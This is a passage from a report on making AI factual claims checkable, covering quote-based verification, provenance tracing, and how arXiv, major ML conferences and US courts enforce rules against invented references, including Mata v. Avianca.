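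These comparisons vary only the treatment of abstention, so they don't show how much the citation reward contributed. The method also needs questions with known answers and a list of the facts behind them, which nobody has for a new discovery. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could teach a model to abstain more often on subjects it knows less well, such as minority cultures.

### Output that is built to be checked

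AI systems could also make their output easier to check. *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that an AI system answer factual questions with an exact quotation from a primary source, name its author, and link to that passage in the full document. A simple program or a small model would check the quotation against the source. When more is at stake, a stronger model would look for evidence for and against the claim. The system would label its own inferences so that readers don't mistake them for the source's words.

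A commenter objected that this works only if somebody has already written down the fact at the right level for the reader. An explanation, a synthesis or original reasoning has no single passage to quote. The author agreed that these make up most of what people want from language models, and suggested that the model write its synthesis from retrieved sources, check the result against them and display the sources beside it.

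That answer would let a reader check each fact in a synthesis without searching for it, but the reader would still have to judge whether the facts justify the conclusion, as in the example of the museum's extra visitors. Copyright may be another obstacle. According to another commenter, the instructions for Claude's web version limited it to one quotation of fewer than 15 words per source.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a larger system called provenance tracing. Software would split documents into individual claims, follow each claim's citations back to the original data, and score the reliability of every link. A reader could click on a claim in an article or an AI answer and see the whole chain. AI output without sources would count as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to build systems that cite sources.

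Such a chain could also help with truth checks, for example by showing that ten travel sites had copied the museum's opening time from its own page. Forethought also wants the software to detect circular citations. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to building the system, but expects errors to accumulate when language models judge one link after another. The system would also be expensive and most useful at a large scale, so the first users would get little from it.

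### What do institutions enforce?

Publishers of research have begun to punish invented references. In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv clarified its penalties in a statement quoted by FlowingData (2026). Authors are responsible for errors, incorrect references and misleading content, even if an AI system produced them. If there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output, such as invented references or comments that the model left in the text, arXiv bans them for a year. After that, it accepts their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first.

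In practice, the policy is somewhat more flexible. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the peer-review requirement applies in some cases and typically ends after three papers. arXiv uses a detection program and readers' complaints to find suspect papers. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

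The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, treats a substantial falsehood or misrepresentation written by a language model as an ethics violation by the paper's authors under its 2026 policy. During the review period, ICLR announced that it was rejecting papers with false claims and misrepresentations as well as invented references.

But the conference systematically checked only the references. ICLR (2026) describes a program that looked up every reference in several databases and on the web. The program raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each flagged paper before the conference could reject it, and authors could appeal. The conference relied on its reviewers and organisers to notice false claims.

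The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) enforced a similar rule after its reviewers had finished. In the final checks for its 2026 conference, a program and then human experts found non-existent references in more than 100 accepted papers, and the organisers rejected all of those papers. ACL's statement requires authors to confirm that every source exists and is relevant, but the organisers rejected these papers only because they cited sources that did not exist.

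NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, shows why a mechanical layer is useful even when experts read every paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 invented citations in about 53 papers accepted for the 2025 conference. Each paper had passed three to five expert reviewers. Under the 2025 rules, authors who used a language model already had to check that their references existed, were correct and suited the context, and the conference could revoke a publication. The 2026 handbook makes authors responsible for the correctness of all content.

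The NeurIPS board told Fortune (2026) that an incorrect reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper. An author may have known the right source and asked a model only to format the reference. This is a fair objection to treating a failed provenance check as proof that the research is wrong. arXiv is harsher, holding that if the authors didn't check the model's output, readers can't trust anything in the paper.

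These rules therefore cover misdescribed sources and false claims to varying degrees, but organised enforcement concentrates on references that don't exist. An invented reference is comparatively easy to prove. To prove that a paper misdescribes a real source, someone has to read both, and the authors can dispute the interpretation.

Courts also have rules that cover more than invented references. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign a filing certify that their legal claims rest on existing law or a reasonable argument for changing it, and that their factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation. A real case cited for the opposite of what it decided can therefore break the rule. The opposing side also has a reason to look up the citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't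 find several cases cited against their client. ChatGPT had invented them, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine on the lawyers responsible and their firm.
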